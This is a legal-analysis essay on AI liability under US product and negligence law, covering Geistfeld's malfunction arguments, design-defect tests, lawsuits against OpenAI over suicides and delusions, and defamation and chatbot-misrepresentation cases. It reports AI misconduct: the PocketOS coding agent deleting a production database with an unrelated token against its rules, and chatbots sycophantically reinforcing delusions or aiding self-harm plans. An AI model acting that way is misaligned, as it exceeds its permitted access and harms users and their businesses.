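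Geistfeld thinks AI safeguards are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so every crash or harmful output that gets through departs from that intention, however carefully the developer designed the system and even if nobody could have prevented the failure. This makes the developer strictly liable for anything short of perfection, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safeguards.

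How much the tax would discourage safeguards depends on what happens to developers who don't use them. Suppose a model without a filter injures 100 people a year, and a filter would prevent 95 of those injuries. With the filter, the developer pays for the remaining 5. Without it, the injured people have to prove something else, most likely that leaving out the filter was a design defect. If more than 5 of them would succeed, the filter still reduces what the developer pays, ignoring its own cost. Omitting a filter that prevents 95% of injuries is a fairly obvious design defect, so the developer would probably install it.

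If a weaker filter prevented only 30 of the 100 injuries, the developer would be strictly liable for the other 70. The filter would then increase the developer's payments unless more than 70 of the 100 people could have won their claims without it. The tax is therefore a problem mainly for partial safeguards. Many safeguards for language models are probably partial, including rules in a prompt.

Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, building on work by the legal scholar Michael Green. On this reading, the section rests on a "tort warranty", a promise about safety that the law attaches to a product. Unlike an ordinary contract warranty, it protects people who didn't buy from the maker, and the seller can't disclaim it. The warranty is breached if the product performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have received an adequate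 warning of inherent dangers don't expect the product to remove all risk, so a single AI-caused harm isn't necessarily a malfunction.

A court might not need the new history to read section 3 of the Third Restatement as including consumer expectations. The article *Restatement Third, Torts* says they survive in that section, and Idaho's malfunction cases also refer to what a consumer would reasonably contemplate. If a judge can already read section 3 this way, the perfection tax results more from one interpretation of the current rule than from the rule itself.

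### Whether a goal is a specification

The contrast between an airbag and a filter depends partly on how we describe them. An airbag has a goal too, protecting people in a crash, and engineers turned that goal into triggers. Many content filters also have a trigger. A classifier scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the program blocks anything above, say, 0.9. If a harmful text scores 0.88 and gets through, the filter has done what its code specifies.

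Airbag engineers, however, can write down what the sensors should respond to, and an expert can later check whether the sensors worked that way. Nobody wrote down which sentences should score 0.88, since the classifier learned its scores from examples. A court that wants to know what the developer intended has only the goal, the threshold and any error rates the developer measured, so it would be natural for the court to rely on the goal.

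Even then, developers often don't code the goal as an absolute rule. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from points for good and bad results, a safety goal is usually coded as a penalty. Suppose an agent in training earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 100 for destroying data. A shortcut that raises its chance of finishing from 90% to 95% is worth 0.05 points on average. Training will favour the shortcut as long as it destroys data less than once in 2,000 tasks, even if the developer wanted no data destroyed at all.

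Goals can also make the intention test too lenient. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked for coffee and buys a coffee plantation, which meets the goal in a way nobody wanted. When the goal is to prevent something, every failure is a departure from it. But a goal to achieve something can be met in so many ways that a terrible result may count as success. The PocketOS agent had both kinds of goal, since it was meant to complete a task in staging and its rules forbade guessing. Deleting a volume might have helped it complete the task while breaking the rule against guessing.

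A malfunction also does not automatically make the developer liable. Under Section 3, a jury "may" infer a defect, and the Third Circuit treats a malfunction as circumstantial evidence of one, so a developer could respond with evidence that the model matched its design. Geistfeld's conclusion follows only if the departure from intention is itself the defect. The Third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect by reference to the "intended design", which is not obviously the same as the intended result. A court that distinguishes the two could avoid most of the tax.

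### Writing a weaker goal

If intention sets the standard, developers have a reason to set weaker goals. A carmaker could replace "do not crash" with "reduce crashes". An AI developer could say its filter is meant to stop 99% of harmful outputs. If the model would otherwise produce a million harmful outputs a day, 10,000 could get through daily with the filter still working as intended. Someone harmed by one of them would have to show that the filter was missing its 99% target overall, and the developer would hold most of the data.

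The word "manifest" limits this escape somewhat. The Third Circuit quotes a Virgin Islands court on a product's "manifestly intended function", which suggests a purpose that outsiders can recognise. A tolerance in an internal file wouldn't meet that description, so the developer would have to publish it. Few companies would want to advertise that their agent deletes production data no more than once in 10,000 sessions. Publishing such figures would help customers compare products and decide how much access to give an agent.

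A developer could more easily avoid the malfunction doctrine by using vague wording, like Cursor's line about guardrails that "can stop" destructive commands. The injured person could still claim that the design was defective, but could not use the doctrine to infer a defect from the accident. The intention test could therefore treat a developer that states a clear safety goal more harshly than one that doesn't. Geistfeld's objection to the test is persuasive on this point, even if the perfection tax is small.

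### What a warning can settle

Under the expectation test, the parties argue about the warning instead of the maker's goal. Someone who reads that an AI system "can make mistakes" might expect anything from a wrong date in an essay to a deleted database, as often as once a week or as rarely as once in a lifetime. If US courts accepted such a one-sentence notice as adequate, developers could avoid liability for almost anything.

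This would also undermine the tort warranty. Geistfeld says that sellers can't disclaim it, but a broad enough warning would have much the same effect as a disclaimer unless it told people something they could act on. If Cursor had warned users that its agent may use any credential it finds, including one for production, Crane could have searched his files for tokens before starting. That warning would change what a user can reasonably expect, whereas a warning that the agent "can make mistakes" mostly protects the vendor.

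Frequency is harder to convey in a warning. Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), an interview with Geistfeld, compares AI models to drugs, where the law already has to work with statements like a 3% chance of a side effect. He was discussing how to prove causation, but the comparison is also useful for warnings, because a patient who knows the rate can weigh it against the benefit. An agent's failure rate depends heavily on the user's files and permissions, so a single figure could mislead many readers. A developer might do better to describe the situations in which its agent tends to go wrong and give the rates it measured in them.

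Some of the people affected never see the warning. The renters who arrived to collect cars that Saturday had probably never heard of Cursor, and the person injured by a driverless car may be a pedestrian. It isn't clear why a warning to the buyer should lower what a pedestrian is entitled to expect. Anyone proposing an expectation test for AI agents would need to address this, perhaps by asking what an informed member of the public would accept.

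### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld's views carry extra weight because of his position at the American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements. In October 2024, the Institute's Council approved a project on AI liability, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan are drafting the text as its reporters. The advisers include Green and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The project will produce principles rather than a Restatement because there are too few court decisions on AI to restate.

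The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI covers bodily injury and property damage, according to *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* on the Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser. That scope may exclude deleted bookings and the lost time that made up much of PocketOS's loss.

The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting on one draft for 26 June 2026 and planned another on a preliminary draft for 30 October. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so the public can't tell whether either one adopts the expectation test. Posts on the Institute's blog don't necessarily represent its position. In the interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, published in May, Geistfeld said that the first attempt to separate AI products from AI services was "received lukewarmly" and that the drafters had gone back to work on it. The distinction matters for the malfunction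 doctrine because section 3 applies only to products. He expected the whole project to take "easily a decade", though courts may cite drafts much sooner.

Geistfeld also expected some "targeted rules of strict liability" for cases in which a model's opacity makes fault too hard to prove, but he opposes going much further. In the abstract of another paper, which Robinette posted on a law blog, Geistfeld argues that broad strict liability would make people pay twice for insurance. Many injured people already have health insurance, and the price of an AI product would also have to cover the developer's liability insurance for the same injuries.

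No direct reply to the July article seems to have appeared, and the ALI Adviser had listed none by August. The nearest thing to an alternative comes from Ramakrishnan, the project's other reporter, who would put a malfunction rule into negligence law. The rule would cover models that clearly violate "legitimate expectations of safe performance". The two reporters disagree about which branch of law should contain the rule, but both define a malfunction at least partly by what people expect.

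### Two tests for one deletion

The intention test and the expectation test can disagree in either direction, as two hypothetical vendors of coding agents show:

| What the vendor has published | What ordinary users know | Intention test | Expectation test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A goal that the agent never deletes production data unasked | A prominent warning describes how such deletions happen and how often | Every deletion is a malfunction | Probably no malfunction |
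| A technical report that allows one such deletion per 10,000 sessions | Nothing, because few users read the report | No malfunction within that rate | Probably a malfunction |

For the PocketOS agent, Crane probably does better under the intention test. The deletion went against the evident purpose of the agent's rule on destructive commands, even if not its wording. Under the expectation test, Cursor could point to its cautious documentation and to earlier reports of agents that ignored instructions. Those might show that developers expected an agent to run a bad command occasionally, but they are weaker evidence that developers expected one to take a token from an unrelated file and use it on a production volume. On the public facts, Crane has a reasonable argument under both tests, though a specific warning from Cursor would have weakened only the argument under the expectation test.

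The result is nearly the opposite for Railway's API. The operation did what its documentation described, so under the intention test it did not malfunction. Railway's chief executive may have intended something else, but that intention was not manifest to anyone reading the documentation. Under the expectation test, Crane could argue that customers who had 48 hours to undo a deletion in Railway's dashboard would expect the same from its API. Railway would answer that its documentation described the deletion as permanent, and the court would have to decide whether that was an adequate warning.

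## Design defects and warnings in the US chatbot cases

A claimant alleging a design defect doesn't have to show a malfunction. They can accept that the product did what its maker built it to do, and argue that the maker should have built it differently. The shared weights are an obstacle to the other theories, but they help the claimant here because if one copy has a dangerous tendency, every copy has it.

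The main US lawsuits over chatbots and physical harm take this approach. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his self-destructive thoughts, and that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

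### Choices behind a pattern of behaviour

The Raines' lawyers attack a series of decisions by OpenAI. They list features of GPT-4o that they say encouraged dependence, including a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner, and a tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy). They also trace changes in OpenAI's written rules. By their account, ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed it to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told ChatGPT to take extra care with it.

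If these allegations are correct, ChatGPT was behaving within its specification when it kept talking. A reply that helped Raine plan his death would still have violated its instructions, because OpenAI never permitted that. The lawyers blame such a violation on the two instructions together, arguing that they contradicted each other, so a model that followed the first would predictably break the second.

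In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets long. This describes something closer to a lapse than to a design choice, but it may not help OpenAI much against a design claim. If safety training degrades in long conversations in every copy of the model, then allowing very long conversations without a separate check is also a design choice.

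Other harmful outputs fit a design claim less well. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A wrong answer about symptoms looks like the kind of error any chatbot sometimes makes. To prove a design defect, the pastor would probably have to show that OpenAI could have made such answers rarer or less convincing at a reasonable cost.

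### Two ways to prove a bad design

California courts have used two tests for design defects since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a claimant can win under either. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, relies on both. His lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him on the day of the attempt.

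Under the consumer expectations test, plaintiffs argue that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. With this argument, they don't have to call an expert on model training or propose a better design. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The test covers a car that explodes while waiting at a traffic light, for example. But people don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular kind of collision, so a jury has to weigh the risks and benefits of that design with help from experts.

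A chatbot that encourages a man in crisis to believe he is Christ seems fairly close to the exploding car. A model that fails to recognise a dangerous request disguised as fiction is more like the wheel, because ordinary users have little idea how reliably any model could recognise such requests.

California's risk-utility test is unusually helpful to claimants because, once they show that the design caused the injury, *Barker* requires the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This matters for AI because developers hold most of the data on violation rates. The Restatement (Third) has a more demanding version, which expects the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have not widely adopted that version, though most use some form of risk-utility test. Florida's Supreme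 Court rejected the Restatement's version in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer expectations test.

An alternative design for a language model can be hard to describe because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that developers don't know precisely why a model produces certain words over others.

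This is a serious obstacle to redesigning the weights, but less of one to adding controls around them. The Raines' main proposal is such a control. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises the allegation).

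Lines's lawyers also compare GPT-4o's behaviour before and after OpenAI made changes. In October 2025, when Lines asked to speak with God, the model replied that it couldn't impersonate a divine being. His lawyers conclude that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. California lets juries hear about later improvements in strict liability cases, though not as proof of negligence. But one reply from a stochastic model, seven months after the attempt, is weak evidence that the rate of dangerous replies had fallen, and weaker evidence that OpenAI could have lowered it in March.

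### A safeguard that cuts violations tenfold

Suppose a coding agent breaks a rule and destroys data in 1 session out of 10,000, at an average cost to the customer of 20,000 dollars. A filter that blocks every risky command would reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. It would also stop 2% of legitimate tasks, and each would take 50 dollars' worth of someone's time to finish by hand. A narrower safeguard would ask the user to confirm any deletion of production data. It would let through twice as many violations as the filter but interrupt only 0.5% of tasks, at a cost of 1 dollar each.

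With one task per session, a million sessions would produce these results:

| Design | Violations | Harm (dollars) | Cost of interruptions (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 100 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Filter on all risky commands | 10 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Confirmation of production deletions | 20 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 405,000 |

Ignoring the cost of building it, a safeguard is worthwhile when

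$$(r_0 - r_1)\,L > b\,c$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the violation rates without and with it, $L$ is the average loss, $b$ is the share of legitimate tasks it interrupts and $c$ is the cost of each interruption. For the filter, the left side is 1.80 dollars per session and the right side is 1 dollar. An agent sold without any safeguard would therefore probably have a defective design.

If the filter blocked 5% of legitimate tasks instead of 2%, it would cost more than it saved, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. But the developer would still lose if the claimant proposed the confirmation step instead. A developer defending the lack of a safeguard has to consider the best one available, not just show that a clumsy one would have annoyed customers.

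The violation rate alone doesn't determine whether the design is defective. With the same violation rate but an average loss of 5,000 dollars, the filter would cost 1 million dollars and prevent 450,000 dollars of harm.

Even with the confirmation step, 20 customers in every million sessions would lose data. If nobody could have built a better agent at a reasonable cost, its design isn't defective under the risk-utility test, and those customers have no design claim. The test therefore allows for some expected errors. The number depends on what engineers can do when the product is sold, so an error rate that is acceptable one year may make a model released the next year defective.

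The claimant also has to show that the missing safeguard caused their own loss. The filter would have prevented 90 of the 100 violations, so any one victim can say that it would probably have helped them. A safeguard that prevents only 30 of 100 might still be worth adding, but the average victim couldn't show that it would probably have helped them. They would need evidence from their own session, such as the results of rerunning it many times with the safeguard on.

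Juries don't have to make calculations like these, and putting a price on a death is much more controversial than pricing a lost database. The downsides of a safeguard are also harder to estimate for a chatbot. Refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them alone at the worst moment. OpenAI can fairly argue that its original flat refusal wasn't the safer design. Human review avoids part of this problem, though it costs money and reduces users' privacy.

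In the complaint, Lines's lawyers cite OpenAI's finding of only 27% compliance with its desired behaviour in challenging mental health conversations, and infer that GPT-4o probably responded badly in about 73% of critical interactions. But they describe the figure as covering models released after Lines's attempt. It also comes from a set of difficult tests, so it doesn't measure compliance across crises in real use.

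They also convert OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania into 800,000 people. With 800 million weekly users, the correct figure is 560,000, which is still large. But OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, so it doesn't establish what the company knew in March.

### What a warning would have to do

In California, a maker's duty to warn covers dangers it knew about or could have known about from the science available at the time. Lines's lawyers say OpenAI should have warned about psychological dependence, the limits of its safety features and the special danger to vulnerable people.

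They argue that a warning would have led Lines to use GPT-4o less and his friends and family to watch how he used it. The claim about friends and family is more convincing, because someone in a manic episode might ignore a notice on the screen, but a relative who had read one beforehand might have recognised what was happening.

A warning about one danger may not cover another. In a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

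Under the Restatement (Third), a maker who could reasonably remove a danger by changing the design generally can't just warn about it. In the coding example, a prominent notice that the agent sometimes deletes production data wouldn't replace the confirmation step.

Sharkey points out that a maker may also have to warn about dangers it discovers after the sale. OpenAI can show a notice to every user who logs in and change the product the same day, whereas a carmaker has to trace the owners of its old cars. A developer of a hosted model therefore has less excuse for leaving a known danger in place.

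### What people expect from generative AI

The best recent evidence about expectations comes from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 scenarios based on reported incidents, most of them about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a model's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that reflect earlier decisions about design and release, such as how developers collect and use data.

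This helps OpenAI somewhat in a case like the pastor's, because a jury might find that ordinary users expect a chatbot to get facts wrong. It also gives some support to families who say the danger lay in design choices they knew nothing about. That support is indirect, because users who know little about data collection may still know about sycophancy.

Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tolsdorf and others in which participants thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. If these views are typical, people expect a chatbot to be wrong much more than they expect it to be dangerous.

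A survey of awareness can't show how safe people expect a product to be, though. Most drivers know that tyres sometimes burst, but they still expect the ones they buy not to. The same problem affects Geistfeld's proposal to define a malfunction by consumers' expectations. Li and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about coding agents, whose users are often professionals.

### The cases in December 2026

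*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important ruling. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She blamed the harmful conversations on the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design features, and said she was not prepared at that stage to call its output protected speech.

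At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI on 3 February, under the number JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The petitioners all attacked the same features of the same product, notably sycophancy and persistent memory, and so presented the harmful outputs as results of its design. The order dealt only with how courts should manage the cases.

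The number of claims has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people sued in San Francisco in October and that their lawyers expect those cases to join the proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. None of the cases had a reported verdict.

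Two lawsuits arise from the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he killed in August 2025. Her estate sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. His estate sued in federal court over his suicide. Both estates allege that ChatGPT's design was defective because it reinforced his delusions, and his estate specifically blames its sycophancy and memory.

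Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in April 2026. He decided only that the state proceedings might not resolve the case, and made no finding about whether GPT-4o was defective.

A survivor and a widow allege in separate lawsuits that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) covers the survivor's suit, from August 2026. Claimants in such cases generally say that the product lacked safeguards to flag concerning behaviour, which would make the harmful output a result of the design.

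In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of these suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. On this view, each answer was correct and there was no lapse. A design claim can survive that argument, because a series of individually harmless answers may still show that the system should have detected where the conversation was heading. But a safeguard sensitive enough to do so would also block many innocent people who ask similar questions, and the gunman's own crime weakens the causal link.

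### OpenAI's other defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If courts agree, the strict liability tests for defective products don't apply, but a claimant can still sue for negligence. Courts have tended to avoid deciding in general whether such software is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts asking whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism. This approach suits claims about memory or age checks, but it is less suited to a claim about the content of one reply, against which a free speech defence would also be strongest.

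Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability for publishing content that other people provide. It may not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies.

In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. This defence has some merit, since no maker can prevent every determined misuse. But product liability law generally expects a maker to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without permission. Under the Restatement (Third), contract terms can't defeat an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product.

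OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both points could matter a great deal to causation. The referrals also suggest that OpenAI hadn't simply built a product to encourage suicide, but they don't show that the design was adequate, because the same model can refer a user to help in one reply and assist a suicide plan in another. If 100 referrals had no effect, OpenAI arguably had a reason to try a stronger safeguard.

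Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the sampler acted independently. The section doesn't make every random output a defect, and OpenAI can still dispute causation.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mostly avoid these arguments. The states' main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They therefore compare the product with OpenAI's statements and don't need to propose a better design. They also mention agents that act against the user's intention, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

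### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. It was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps the parties in similar cases estimate what their claims are worth. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims. The jury therefore decided whether the companies had been careless and didn't apply either of California's tests for a defective design.

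The verdict still shows that a jury can blame a company for features that work as intended. An endless feed works the same way every time someone opens it, so K.G.M. didn't need to prove a violation rate. A chatbot's memory is similar, but sycophancy is a tendency that varies from one reply to the next, so a claimant may need an expert to measure it.

Chatbot claimants have one advantage over K.G.M., because social media companies can blame harmful posts on the people who wrote them. Other juries may disagree with the jury in her case. Lawyers preparing for a further round of trials have since argued over what evidence jurors should hear, including evidence about violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

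### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products. Under the bill, an injured person could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to make users give up these rights.

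The bill doesn't set a tolerable violation rate. Under its design provision, courts would decide whether the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative, so they would still have to compare safeguards, much as in the coding example. A developer could no longer get a case dismissed by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, but could still argue that the remaining errors were too expensive to prevent.

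### The PocketOS agent as a design

Crane would have a good argument that the combination of products that deleted PocketOS's database was badly designed. A confirmation step would have cost little, and Railway added a 48-hour delay within about a week. Crane wouldn't need to find out why the model issued the command or whether that output was rare.

Deciding whose design was defective is harder. Sharkey notes that a component's supplier can be liable for a defect in it, and Anthropic supplied the model as a component of Cursor. But the model couldn't delete anything until Cursor connected it to tools, and Cursor was the company that could most easily have required confirmation. A claim against Anthropic would probably need evidence that Opus 4.6 was unusually prone to act without permission. Railway designed the API operation, and its dashboard already offered a delay, which is strong evidence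 that a safer version of the operation was feasible.

Railway's documented warning that deletion was permanent wouldn't have told Crane that a token he had created for web domains could issue the command.

The largest obstacle is the kind of harm Crane suffered. In most states, product liability law covers injuries to people and damage to other property, but not purely financial losses. A court might treat the deleted data as property, but Railway restored it. The remaining harm was mainly lost business and a weekend of emergency work, so Crane might recover little or nothing under these rules even after proving that the design was defective.

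## Negligence when the maker knows the model will sometimes err

A court that decides a chatbot is a service, not a product, can still hear a negligence claim. In a negligence case, the court judges how the company built, tested, released and supervised the model. California's general rule holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee restates in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill.

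A claimant usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss and was closely enough connected to it. A defendant breaches its duty if a reasonably careful company in its position would have acted differently.

A developer's knowledge of its model's error rate can help either side in a negligence case. It makes the harm foreseeable, so the developer can't claim to have been surprised. But the developer usually knows the rate because it tested the model, and testing is part of being careful.

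Suppose two vendors sell coding agents that each break a rule in 1 session out of 10,000. Vendor A has already added every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Vendor B could have reduced its rate to 1 in 50,000 with a cheap confirmation step, but skipped it to launch a month earlier. The agents fail equally often, but only Vendor B was careless. Whether releasing a model with a known error rate is negligent therefore depends on what else the developer could reasonably have done.

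This comparison is close to the risk-utility test for a design defect, and the two will often lead to the same result. But negligence also covers conduct that has little to do with the design, such as ignoring complaints after release.

### A false accusation that its reader didn't believe

In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial.

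Judge Tracie Cason gave three reasons for rejecting Walters's defamation claim in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. One was that the output did not communicate "actual facts" to Riehl, who had seen ChatGPT's disclaimers, knew that it sometimes made things up, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. Another was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted.

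The remaining reason was that Walters hadn't shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less.

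Cason also considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. She treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert described the company's work against hallucinations as industry-leading, and Walters called no witness to dispute this.

I think Cason was right that a developer isn't negligent merely because it knows its model can make mistakes. Newspapers know they will print some mistakes, and nobody thinks it careless to publish a newspaper. But her reasoning doesn't protect a developer that knows of a frequent error and a cheap way to prevent it, because Walters never tried to prove such knowledge.

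The ruling is weak precedent because it comes from a trial court, whose decisions other courts don't have to follow, and because Walters would have lost even without the finding on negligence. Goldman thinks the case was too weak for anyone to learn much from it about developers' liability. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

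A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, AEI (2025), welcomed the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and to work on reducing errors. The reasoning about warnings applies poorly to agents. A disclaimer protected Walters because a person read ChatGPT's answer and doubted it, whereas the PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway's API, which executed it before anyone could question it.

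### When someone has already complained

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over much worse statements. The Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true.

Starbuck says he had been warning Google since December 2023, when its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. By his account, a Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His complaint also mentions two written notices that reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, before the 22 outputs. A Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company "addressed in 2023"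 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but that doesn't explain outputs from 2025.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation case against Google. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't alleged enough facts about who received the statements, what damage they did, or actual malice. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable, which is a lower standard than in federal court. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that.

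She even let Starbuck keep his theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, though his source was the chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence, for the same reasons that the PocketOS agent's explanation of its actions is.

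The ruling therefore establishes very little about liability. Walters's claim also survived a motion to dismiss, in a one-page order that Law360 covered in *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, but he lost before trial.

If Starbuck can prove that he warned Google, though, his case will be stronger than Walters's on the question of care. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would produce false statements about somebody, while Google allegedly knew that its models kept producing them about Starbuck. There may be no known way to stop a model from inventing facts in general, but a developer can usually stop it from answering questions about a particular person.

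Crane could make a similar argument about notice. Cursor already knew of an agent that had ignored a user's order not to run anything, and Railway had read the forum report about the wrong volume. Railway had only 11 days to act on that report, but its later fix took about a week.

### The airline that relied on its own website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

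In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

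Rivers then found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He reasoned that the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one page over another, or why they should have to check both. These are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the chatbot, but they show little about how carefully Air Canada had tested it. The airline gave no evidence about its testing, so Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer.

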